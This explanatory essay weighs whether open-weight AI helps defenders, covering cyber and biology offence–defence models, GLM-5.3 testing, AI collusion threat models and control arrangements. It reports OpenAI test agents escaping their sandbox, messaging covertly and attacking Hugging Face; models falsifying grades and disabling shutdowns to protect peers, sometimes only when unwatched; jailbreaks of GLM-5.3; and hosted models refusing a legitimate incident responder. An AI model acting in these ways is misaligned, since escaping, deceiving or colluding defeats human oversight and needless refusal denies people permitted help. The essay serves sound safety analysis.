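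Published weights play little part in this. People who download a model get the efficiency it had at release, and the remedy depends on companies with enormous data centres keeping a promise that outsiders would find hard to verify.

The lag figures give a rough idea of how fast self-improvement would have to be to give the leader a large advantage. If efficiency doubles every *d* months and everyone else is *L* months behind, the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as efficient. With a four-month lag and one doubling a year, this factor is about 1.26, so a laboratory with 5 per cent of the computers has about 6 per cent of the effective computing power. For the same lag to produce a hundredfold advantage, efficiency would have to double about every 18 days. A slower pace would be enough if the leader stopped releasing models, because the lag would then grow.

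### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Reports that AI does a large part of a company's research can easily mislead readers about how much faster that research goes. Suppose AI does a fraction *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest no faster than before. Research then goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating half of the work doubles the speed, and automating 80 per cent makes it five times as fast. Only at 99 per cent does it become a hundred times as fast, and then only if the researchers never have to wait for an experiment to finish or for more chips. Hanson's doubts about Yudkowsky's growth equations rested on bottlenecks of this kind. The model leaves out the benefit of any research AI may attempt that nobody would have had time for.

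The public record up to the autumn of 2026 shows fast progress but no clear runaway. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score then rose in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The new method sped up progress, but the faster pace held steady, whereas a feedback loop should make the line curve upwards.

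Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power was meanwhile quadrupling each year and OpenAI's tripling, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of this pays for serving customers. Still, if AI were already multiplying research output, one might expect such a large increase in spending to produce more than steady progress.

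In November, Epoch AI also gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores. A model can write most of a laboratory's code and still fail at deciding which experiments are worth running. As long as people have to make those decisions, *p* stays well short of 99 per cent.

This evidence is weakest for the scenario that matters most, in which a company's AI starts to improve itself quickly. A point on the ECI doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of research output, so the index could rise steadily while practical progress accelerates. Epoch AI also revised its method in November, and such revisions can shift scores. Above all, the index covers only models that people outside the laboratories can test. A company in this position would see the faster progress first in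 its unreleased systems, and if it kept them private, its public models' scores might still rise by 14 points a year.

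## Does attack beat defence when both sides have similar AI?

Even if the lag vanished and a hospital and a ransomware gang could run the same model, the hospital's safety would still depend on whether the model helped it more than it helped the gang.

This question is about the offence–defence balance, which scholars of war measure in several ways. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists some of them, including how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do, and how difficult attacking is. These measures can give different answers. If hospitals spent a hundred times as much on security as gangs spent on attacking them, but lost almost nothing to ransoms, the balance would seem to favour attack when measured by spending and defence when measured by damage. The paper concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since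 the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is sensible advice for someone who funds security research, but someone deciding whether to publish a model has to know whether giving both sides the same new ability will lead to more harm or less.

### When both sides search harder

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, studied how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through software flaws, extra investment on both sides favours attack when investment is low and defence when it is high enough. A small army can't guard a long border, so an equally small invading army can find a gap. If both armies grow large enough, the defender can cover the whole border. Cheap AI labour works much like a large increase in investment.

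An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen in software. A hospital's login system has 20 flaws. The hospital and a gang both search it, and each finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other. The hospital fixes every flaw it finds, and the gang gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the hospital has not fixed. For a single flaw the chance of this is *p*(1 − *p*), so the gang's chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))²⁰. The last column of the table shows the gang's chance if the hospital fixes in time only 90 per cent of the flaws it finds.

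| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (*p*) | Gang's chance if the hospital fixes all its finds | Gang's chance if the hospital fixes 90% of them in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 85% | 98% |
| 99% | 18% | 90% |

When both sides search badly, the gang probably finds nothing. At 50 per cent it finds about ten flaws, and the hospital has missed about half of those. At 99 per cent the gang finds almost all the flaws, but the hospital has already fixed them. A stronger model that both sides can use therefore makes the hospital less safe in the top half of the table and safer in the bottom half.

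The formula assumes that the two searches are independent. If both sides run the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws. This helps the hospital, because it is more likely to have already fixed any flaw the gang finds. That is a good reason to give defenders whatever model the attackers have, but not to give that model to attackers who lack it. The hospital does better still if its model is better than the gang's. If the hospital finds 99 per cent of the flaws and the gang only 50 per cent, the gang's chance of getting in is about 10 per cent. If the gang has the better model, it is almost certain to get in.

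### Fixing what the search finds

In the last row of the table, the gang's chance rises from 18 to 90 per cent because of about two flaws that the hospital knew about but didn't fix in time. As both sides get better at finding flaws, the outcome depends more on whether the defender fixes them in time.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag behind in technology, argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. If only the attacker invests, the attacker gains an advantage, whatever the theory predicts for two sides that both invest. The paper also cites research on Conti, a ransomware group whose internal records listed open jobs that required considerable knowledge and training. A gang that is short of skilled staff could probably attack more targets if AI did some of the work. A small hospital with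 two IT staff is short of skilled people too, but it has to pay for AI from a budget that also covers nurses.

Speed matters as well as effort. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models intruders who must get past several defences before anyone detects them, and finds that the chance of a breach depends heavily on how fast detection is relative to the intruder. Suppose an intruder needs ten hours to get past each of five defences, and the hospital's monitoring detects intruders at a constant average rate of one every ten hours. His chance of getting through all five unnoticed is about 0.7 per cent (e⁻⁵). If AI halves the time he needs, his chance rises to about 8 per cent (e^−2.5), and the hospital would need ten defences instead of five to bring it back down. If AI also doubles the speed of detection, his chance stays at 0.7 per cent with five defences.

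The paper doesn't predict which side AI will speed up more, because many tactics on both sides are already fast. Defenders have some advantages. They can slow things down on purpose, for example by limiting how quickly data can leave the network or by requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often choose to move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. An approval rule that delays the hospital's own agent overnight can also delay an intruder who needs the same approval.

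### What early access achieved

The evidence from 2026 is much better on how well AI attacks than on how well it defends. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both of the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test long attacks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other, which no model had completed before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Nobody defends these networks, so the results don't show how the model would do against a hospital defended by its own AI.

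Programmes that gave defenders a strong model first are the closest thing to a test of defence. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's report on the Chinese model, that defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If the attackers of early 2026 would have needed months to find those flaws, this was a large gain. But the figure counts flaws found, and a hospital that uses the software benefits only after the maker has written a fix and the hospital has installed it.

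Z.ai ran a similar exercise with security teams in China. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports the company's claim that its systems found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, after experts reviewed the results and removed duplicates. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them medium to high severity. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it had publicly disclosed 53 of the 2,436, or about 2 per cent.

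That low figure partly reflects good practice, since researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the software's maintainers have had time to fix it. It also suggests how much work AI can create for maintainers. The average project received nine reports, and volunteers run many open-source projects in their spare time. AI can draft a fix, but the software stays in the table's last column until somebody has checked that the fix won't break the hospital's pharmacy system.

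### GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried to give defenders a head start with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It published the weights about two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. Two weeks is enough to find many flaws, but few hospitals could install every update in that time, even if all the fixes existed.

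Z.ai's own test results are somewhat encouraging for defenders. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8 per cent scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. If that pattern held, the best open model would help more with finding vulnerabilities, which both sides need to do, than with exploiting them, which mainly attackers need to do. But GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score was more than double its predecessor's, so the pattern may not last long.

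Anthropic's own tests found a smaller gap between GLM-5.3 and an older model, Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues had the models attempt complete attacks on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In a harder internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent and Mythos Preview on 6 per cent. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.2, released two months before GLM-5.3, had failed all of the harder tasks.

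The tests also measured how much human work an attack still takes. A researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and it produced a working attack after eight hours. The researcher spent 20 minutes on it, and the model's work cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This result matters for the 90 per cent column because a software maker that publishes a fix also shows attackers roughly where the flaw was. A hospital that updates once a month is reasonably safe if a specialist needs several weeks to turn that information into an attack, but it is exposed for most of the month if the work takes eight hours.

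In another session, the full model spent a day finding previously unknown browser flaws and combining them into a working attack, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The team reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. Defenders could use the same model to find such flaws, so the result alone doesn't favour either side. But if a browser maker isn't searching its own code with a model this good, attackers can now find its flaws first much more easily.

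The report's case against open release rests mainly on safeguards. Using simple techniques, Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But attackers and defenders both benefit when a model doesn't refuse, so this affects the balance between them less than it may seem. A hospital testing its own login system, for example, needs a model that will try to attack it. Refusals change the balance only when a provider can tell the hospital from a criminal gang, as Anthropic tries to do by vetting its Glasswing partners.

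Anthropic had a commercial interest in these findings, but other testers broadly confirmed how capable the model is. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking up to that point, about four months behind the best American models, including those available only to vetted users. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical. Z.ai did not immediately comment on Irregular's results, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,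 researchers say*, but it had acknowledged at launch that the model could help attackers as well as defenders.

Sceptics questioned how much the findings added. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* pointed out that open models altered to remove their refusals were already common on Hugging Face, often made so that security teams could simulate attacks. It also argued that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take enormous computing power. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because a gang can rent computers or steal time on someone else's, and Meta suggests running a model more than twice as large on two desktop machines.

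Kumari reports Anthropic's view that defenders will need sufficiently capable AI as these abilities spread, which is close to what its critics argued in the July open letter. They disagree about whether defenders should get that AI by downloading it at the same time as everyone else. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as its safety becomes clearer. The illustration supports staged release for software, provided that defenders use the closed stage to install fixes as well as to find flaws.

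### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

Some advocates of open models point to Linux, whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that publishing AI research can't be assumed to favour defence, as disclosing a vulnerability often does in computer security. Publishing a discovery helps people misuse it and also helps people protect against misuse. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether adequate defences are possible and whether attackers would have made the discovery without the publication. Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had borrowed their views on the subject from the older debate in computer security.

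Disclosure is unusually helpful in software because a flaw usually has an owner who can repair it, and the same repair works on every copy with almost no extra work. If a researcher tells a browser maker about a flaw, a few engineers can protect a billion people. If a researcher publishes a better way to imitate someone's voice, nobody can send an update to all the grandparents who might receive a call. The effect of disclosure also depends on what attackers already know. Publishing a flaw that criminals already use gives them nothing new, but publishing one that only its discoverer knows may lead to attacks.

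An open model that can find software flaws falls between these cases. Defenders can make good use of what it finds, but only whoever runs the model sees the results, and a gang that finds a flaw will not report it to the software's maker.

### Biology

Fixes spread much more slowly in medicine. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it in December, by which time Covid had killed more than 1.5 million people worldwide. Trials and building up manufacturing took most of that year, and vaccinating the public took much longer. A better AI could hardly have shortened the design stage. It might have helped with the rest, but people would still have had to give the injections.

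Delay does more harm in an epidemic than in most computer attacks, because the harm grows by itself. A hypothetical outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every week would reach about two million cases after 100 days if nothing slowed it. Detecting and responding to it a week earlier would halve that number. AI that speeds up detection can therefore help defenders a great deal, but they still start behind the attacker, who chooses when to begin.

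Parity in AI therefore helps defenders less here. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-predicting model that may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. The paper notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the balance between attack and defence varies widely across technologies, with some, such as missiles, probably favouring attack. It adds that a lead in AI stops helping once models in a field are nearly as good as they can get, and the outcome then depends on whether the field itself favours attack or defence. The bottom row of the table in the software illustration shows this limit, where a hospital that fixes everything is fairly safe, but defenders in biology may not be safe even at the limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study which suggests that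 attack currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage. The report also warns that work on AI defences can speed up attackers, since both rely on much the same knowledge.

The best evidence on the other side is that a biological attacker faces slow physical work too. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks of the kind needed to work with viruses. Some could use the leading language models of mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core series, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the internet group, which is not a meaningful difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere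 from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial suggests that people who can get good advice still lack the skill to carry it out. It provides little evidence about attackers with training and money, or about models released since the summer of 2025. Because so few people in either group finished the whole series, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on finishing it.

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander also draws comfort from physical limits. He points out that most of the classic agents of bioterrorism, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale because they don't spread from person to person. He adds that published lists leave out would-be attackers whom the authorities caught before they released anything. This is reassuring about the attacks people have tried so far, but it doesn't cover an attacker who uses something contagious, the case that worries Bengio and Amodei most.

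In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg bases his proposals on biology on the same physical limits. He wants governments to concentrate on controlling the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling the spread of knowledge. He also wants regulators to test and approve new treatments faster. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a significant scale, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking.

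He is probably right that materials are easier to control than knowledge, and the controls would help against an attacker with any model, open or closed. But they need suppliers in every country to cooperate, because an attacker will look for one who doesn't. Faster approval would shorten only part of the delay, since factories and clinics would still have to make and deliver the treatment. Byrnes's worry that defence comes too late for some disasters therefore remains. Lack of profit would also do little to deter someone who wants to kill people, and nothing to deter an AI with its own reason to do so.

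The critics have to accept that closed models can also hinder defenders. Alexander notes that Claude Fable readily refuses biology questions, and a refusal that stops a terrorist also stops a hospital laboratory trying to identify an unusual infection. An open model would answer the laboratory. Vetting could also get the laboratory an answer, though it would be as slow as vetting hospitals.

Zuckerberg says that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". A company that had released open weights could adjust only its later releases, so the controls on materials would need to work before a model that gave attackers real help came out.

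## Would the defending AIs stay on the human side?

Even if the hospital has a model as good as the attacker's, plenty of computing power, and staff who install every fix, it still depends on the loyalty of the AI that guards its network. Critics who worry more about misalignment than misuse think the good-AI argument fails here because it relies on good AIs that nobody yet knows how to make.

### A thousand AIs with strange goals

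Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this objection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. They argue on the supplement page *What if there are lots of different AIs?* that the number of AIs hardly matters if none of them cares about people. They expect training to give AIs goals that nobody wanted, so a thousand AIs would have a thousand slightly different strange goals. They write that if developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might strike a deal that won people a tenth of the universe, but they think developers are nowhere near making even one in ten good.

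The argument depends heavily on how rare good AIs are. If each AI had an independent 10 per cent chance of being good, a group of 20 would contain at least one good AI about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the chance were one in a million, even a group of a thousand would contain a good one only about 0.1 per cent of the time. So having more AIs helps people who can already align some of them, but does almost nothing for people who can't align any.

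Yudkowsky and Soares want an AI whose concern for people will survive as it and its successors become far more capable than any human. A hospital needs only an agent that reports intruders this year, and it can check fairly well whether current models do that. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection is therefore much more serious for the rogue-AI form of the good-AI argument than for the misuse form.

### Agreements that leave people out

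In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky (2022) imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks they would naturally cooperate with each other and not with people. An agreement requires each party to judge whether the others will keep it. Superintelligences might do this by reasoning about each other's code, which people can't do reliably.

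He expects the same problem when people use one AI to check another. Suppose an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples designs some tiny machines, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips has to inspect the design. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any inspector that approves the design. The designer doesn't need to know what the inspector wants, as long as the inspector can verify the commitment.

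Such a deal would attract them because each could expect more from it than from being shut down. Suppose each of two AIs values running the world its own way at 1, and values both the other's victory and its own shutdown at 0. If they overthrow people together and toss a coin for the world, each can expect 0.5, compared with 0 if it is shut down. The deal loses its appeal only if their goals are exact opposites, so that one's victory is worth −1 to the other and the average falls to 0. Zuckerberg hopes for laboratories whose models have different values, but two AIs can have very different goals and still gain from a deal.

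The AIs may not even have to negotiate an alliance. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, compares them to two criminals who have agreed to say they were in a café. If the criminals know each other well enough, they will give the same answer about what they ate without having discussed it.

Even if the AIs kept each other in check, people might not benefit. *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. A blog post in reply, *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), warns that the AIs might deal with each other in this way and still act as an unchecked government towards humans. One critic argued to Yudkowsky that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a jargon and meet each other far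 more often than they meet any client, yet the courts mostly work. But lawyers are also citizens who live under the verdicts they help to produce, and the equivalent may not be true of AIs.

Yudkowsky still rejects Hanson's hope that shared law would protect people. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, he and Soares compare people to hens, because nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that he will rob his neighbours. They say the AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or jointly build a new AI that both sides trusted. People would be unable to tell whether such a proposal was fair or a swindle.

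Others think law could still keep AIs on the human side. The essay *The case for AI property rights* makes much the same argument as Hanson and proposes giving AIs property rights so they would have something to lose in a rebellion. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, uses game theory to argue that today's law traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disabling the other. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue, both sides could gain from many small deals and would have a reason to keep the peace.

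The farmer's neighbours feel safe because they are obviously not hens. AIs might have less reason to, since they differ enormously in ability and the strongest model may be well behind a few months later. An AI that expects to be overtaken has some reason to want rules that protect the weak. This supports Hanson's argument, but only while the weaker AIs have enough power to insist on such rules and people keep some power too.

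Another reply is that some of the AIs may be partly aligned. One participant in an online debate with Yudkowsky imagined two AIs, one that wants people alive but without pleasure and one that wants them alive with more pleasure. The two could compromise by leaving people as they are. AIs like these would have more in common with one another than with the rest, so they might form the more stable coalition. But this again requires at least a few AIs out of twenty to care somewhat about people, which Yudkowsky and Soares think can't be achieved.

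### Making collusion fragile

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, disputes the assumption that capable AIs would inevitably collude. He made the case in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, returned to it in 2022, and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He considers AIs that answer questions, such as how to design a part or whether a plan is safe. He grants that each one might be untrustworthy, and asks how to arrange several of them so that collusion would be a losing strategy.

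He argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar participants who can talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly, see what the others do, and all know that these conditions hold. It is hardest among many dissimilar participants who can't communicate, each make a single decision, know little about their circumstances, and can be exposed by any one defector.

Suppose the hospital uses an AI to write its software updates, and the AI hides a way in for an intruder. Four other AIs, from different developers, each examine the update. They have no contact with each other or with the AI that wrote it, keep no memory of earlier updates, and don't know which other AIs are checking. If any of them objects, a person looks at the code. If each has a 30 per cent chance of letting the update through, by mistake or on purpose, and these chances are independent, it will get past all four about 0.8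 per cent of the time (0.3⁴). An AI that tried to collude would also risk another checker reporting the flaw.

Drexler says such designs are practical because people already have good reasons to get several answers, use diverse critics and give each program only the information it needs. The four checkers would use more computing time, but this would cost much less than a breach.

One commenter, not fully persuaded, pointed out that copies of a model may have no reason to betray each other, and doubted that anyone could do much to limit communication between models on the internet, where many of them will probably work. Drexler replied that several copies should count as a single source. His broader claim was only that some arrangements can prevent collusion, so an example of one that can't doesn't refute it. But a defender still has to know whether their own arrangement works.

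Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate with each other, but asked how anyone could use them to stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler would use them to build defences before the stronger AIs arrived, since defenders could move first and gather enormous physical resources. His plan resembles Buterin's, with very capable AI doing the design work, and both fail if the dangerous AI arrives first.

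Whether or not Drexler is right about superintelligence, his conditions don't come about simply because many people have AI. Someone has to create them.

| What makes collusion harder | Checkers inside one hospital | Separate AIs across the internet |
|---|---|---|
| One defector can spoil the plan | Yes, if any checker can stop an update | Often not, since a few rogue AIs can act without the others |
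| The AIs differ in origin and aims | Yes, if the hospital chooses them for it | Partly, because many have a common parent |
| They can't communicate freely | Yes, if the hospital controls the links | No |
| Each makes one decision and forgets it | Yes | Rarely, since agents work for hours and keep notes |

Open weights help with the middle column. A hospital that downloads its checkers can cut them off from the internet, keep the same versions for years, and ask a fresh copy the same question to see whether the answer changes. It can't stop a provider from updating a hosted model. This is a good argument for giving defenders open models, but the safety comes from how the hospital arranges its AIs, and models running elsewhere add nothing to it.

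### How different are open models?

The hospital's four checkers protect it only if they fail independently. Open models come from companies in several countries, but thousands of them are fine-tuned versions of a few parents. Others are distilled from another model, as Meta's Muse Glimmer was from Muse Spark. Even models with no common parent are mostly transformers trained on much the same public text. A buyer can't easily find out how closely two models are related, because most developers of open weights don't publish their training data.

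Suppose each checker has a 30 per cent chance of missing the bad update, and 10 of those percentage points come from a flaw that all four inherited. The update then gets past all of them a little over 10 per cent of the time, instead of 0.8 per cent. Adding a hundred more checkers from the same family would not bring this below 10 per cent, but one good checker from another family might.

"Subliminal Learning", a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues, suggested that related models might also share flaws that nobody could see in the training data. The researchers told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything but the numbers and trained a "student" model on them. The student then named cats as its favourite animal much more often, though the lists never mentioned them. The researchers reported that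 misalignment could also pass from teacher to student this way. The effect generally appeared only when both models came from the same or closely matched starting weights, so it seems to depend on the two networks having nearly the same internal structure.

Later work suggests the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced it in open models to LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The trait passed only when the add-on was neither too small nor too large. The best size for passing on a fondness for cats was different from the best size for eagles, and a fondness for dolphins never passed. When the researchers retrained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

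The effect also depended on the model's standing instructions. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when the instructions were blank. Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether LoRA also explains the strong results in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them for customers.

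Ordinary distillation is a bigger worry for a hospital than hidden messages in lists of numbers, which probably pose little threat to it. Ordinary distillation also works between unrelated models. If a popular model has a habit of overlooking a certain kind of attack, the habit will be visible in its answers, and any model trained on enough of those answers can learn it.

### What current models do for one another

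Researchers can test whether current AIs would report each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave models routine jobs at a fictional AI company, such as grading another model or looking after its files. The company's documents revealed that doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, but all eight sometimes did, for example by giving false grades or interfering with the shutdown. The eight came from six American and Chinese developers, and three had open weights.

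The rates varied widely. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two had previously worked well together. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, calling the task unethical and asking for an appeals process. The models also protected others that had been uncooperative, though less often. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when another model was present and in 1 per cent when it was alone.

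These results bear on loyalty because many plans for safe AI, including Drexler's, have some AIs check others. They also cast doubt on diversity as a safeguard, since models from different companies failed in the same direction. An open refusal like Haiku's is much less dangerous than a false grade, because the person in charge at least learns that the job hasn't been done.

These results are weaker evidence that AIs will side with each other against people. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that her team didn't know why the models behaved this way. The models may have been playing a role, repeating patterns from human writing, or applying their training against causing harm too broadly. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that it might be "something resembling AI solidarity".

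A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the main effect but casts doubt on solidarity among AIs as the explanation. When the models' work could get a human employee fired instead of getting an AI shut down, they protected the human about as much. They seem to have been reluctant to harm any colleague, human or AI. That is a kinder motive than solidarity, but a hospital can't rely on a defending AI that spares attackers for either reason. The replication also found that larger models in one open family, Qwen3.5, showed less of the behaviour, though the decline was uneven.

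The experiments don't test Yudkowsky's claim about superintelligence, because the models didn't bargain, had nothing to gain, and didn't verify each other's promises by reading code. Nothing public suggests that current models can read one another's weights well enough to do that. Even the coordination among OpenAI's agents in July 2026 took place through ordinary messages. If AIs become able to read each other's weights, people may by then have similar tools for reading them. AIs that trust each other only after an inspection would also have to let themselves be inspected.

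For now, a hospital can measure the loyalty of its defending AIs by planting faults in one agent and counting how often another reports them. The result might be too optimistic, because some models in the original study graded accurately when they thought people were watching and falsified the grades when they thought nobody was.

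## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test case

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which used AI to detect the attack and work out what the agents had done. This is the closest public case to a real trial of the good-AI argument, and both advocates and critics of open weights say it supports their position.

### The intrusion

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. To see their full ability, it ran them without the safeguards that stop its public models from helping with attacks. The models worked on isolated virtual computers whose only route outside was an internal service for installing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models found previously unknown flaws in that service, reached the internet, and began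 searching other companies' systems for help with the test.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online. On Saturday 11 July agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By Sunday they had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers that work together) and were collecting more credentials.

Early the next week, Hugging Face's monitoring system detected the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system uses a language model to separate real threats from the many security alerts that come in each day, and it found the intrusion through a pattern across several alerts. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack, writes for the SANS Institute that the agents'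 earlier probing had also set off signals, but each was too weak on its own to reach a person. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

The agents did little lasting damage. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected with the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and the agents sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. A ransom gang with the same access would have had no reason to be so careful.

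When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The agents had turned back to OpenAI's own internal networks, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. A security alert that day started an investigation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

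OpenAI could have known much sooner. During a training run on 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents in the software service, and in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. When heavy agent activity crashed the service on 4 July, the security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The people leading the rebuild didn't know what the messages meant, so the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

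### The models that refused

Hugging Face still had to find out what the intruder had touched. The agents had left thousands of records, including decoys and pieces of test code that looked like malware. The company first tried to analyse the logs with leading hosted models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

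Hugging Face switched to the open model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. With its help, staff took hours instead of the usual days to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real harm from decoys. They also decoded most of the material the agents had encrypted. Because the model ran in-house, the analysis didn't send attack data or stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before they need one.

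Hugging Face also wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The same refusals would have stopped a criminal who submitted the same code, and Hugging Face objected that the providers couldn't tell it apart from a criminal. Advocates who cite the incident as an argument against safeguards in general go further than Hugging Face did.

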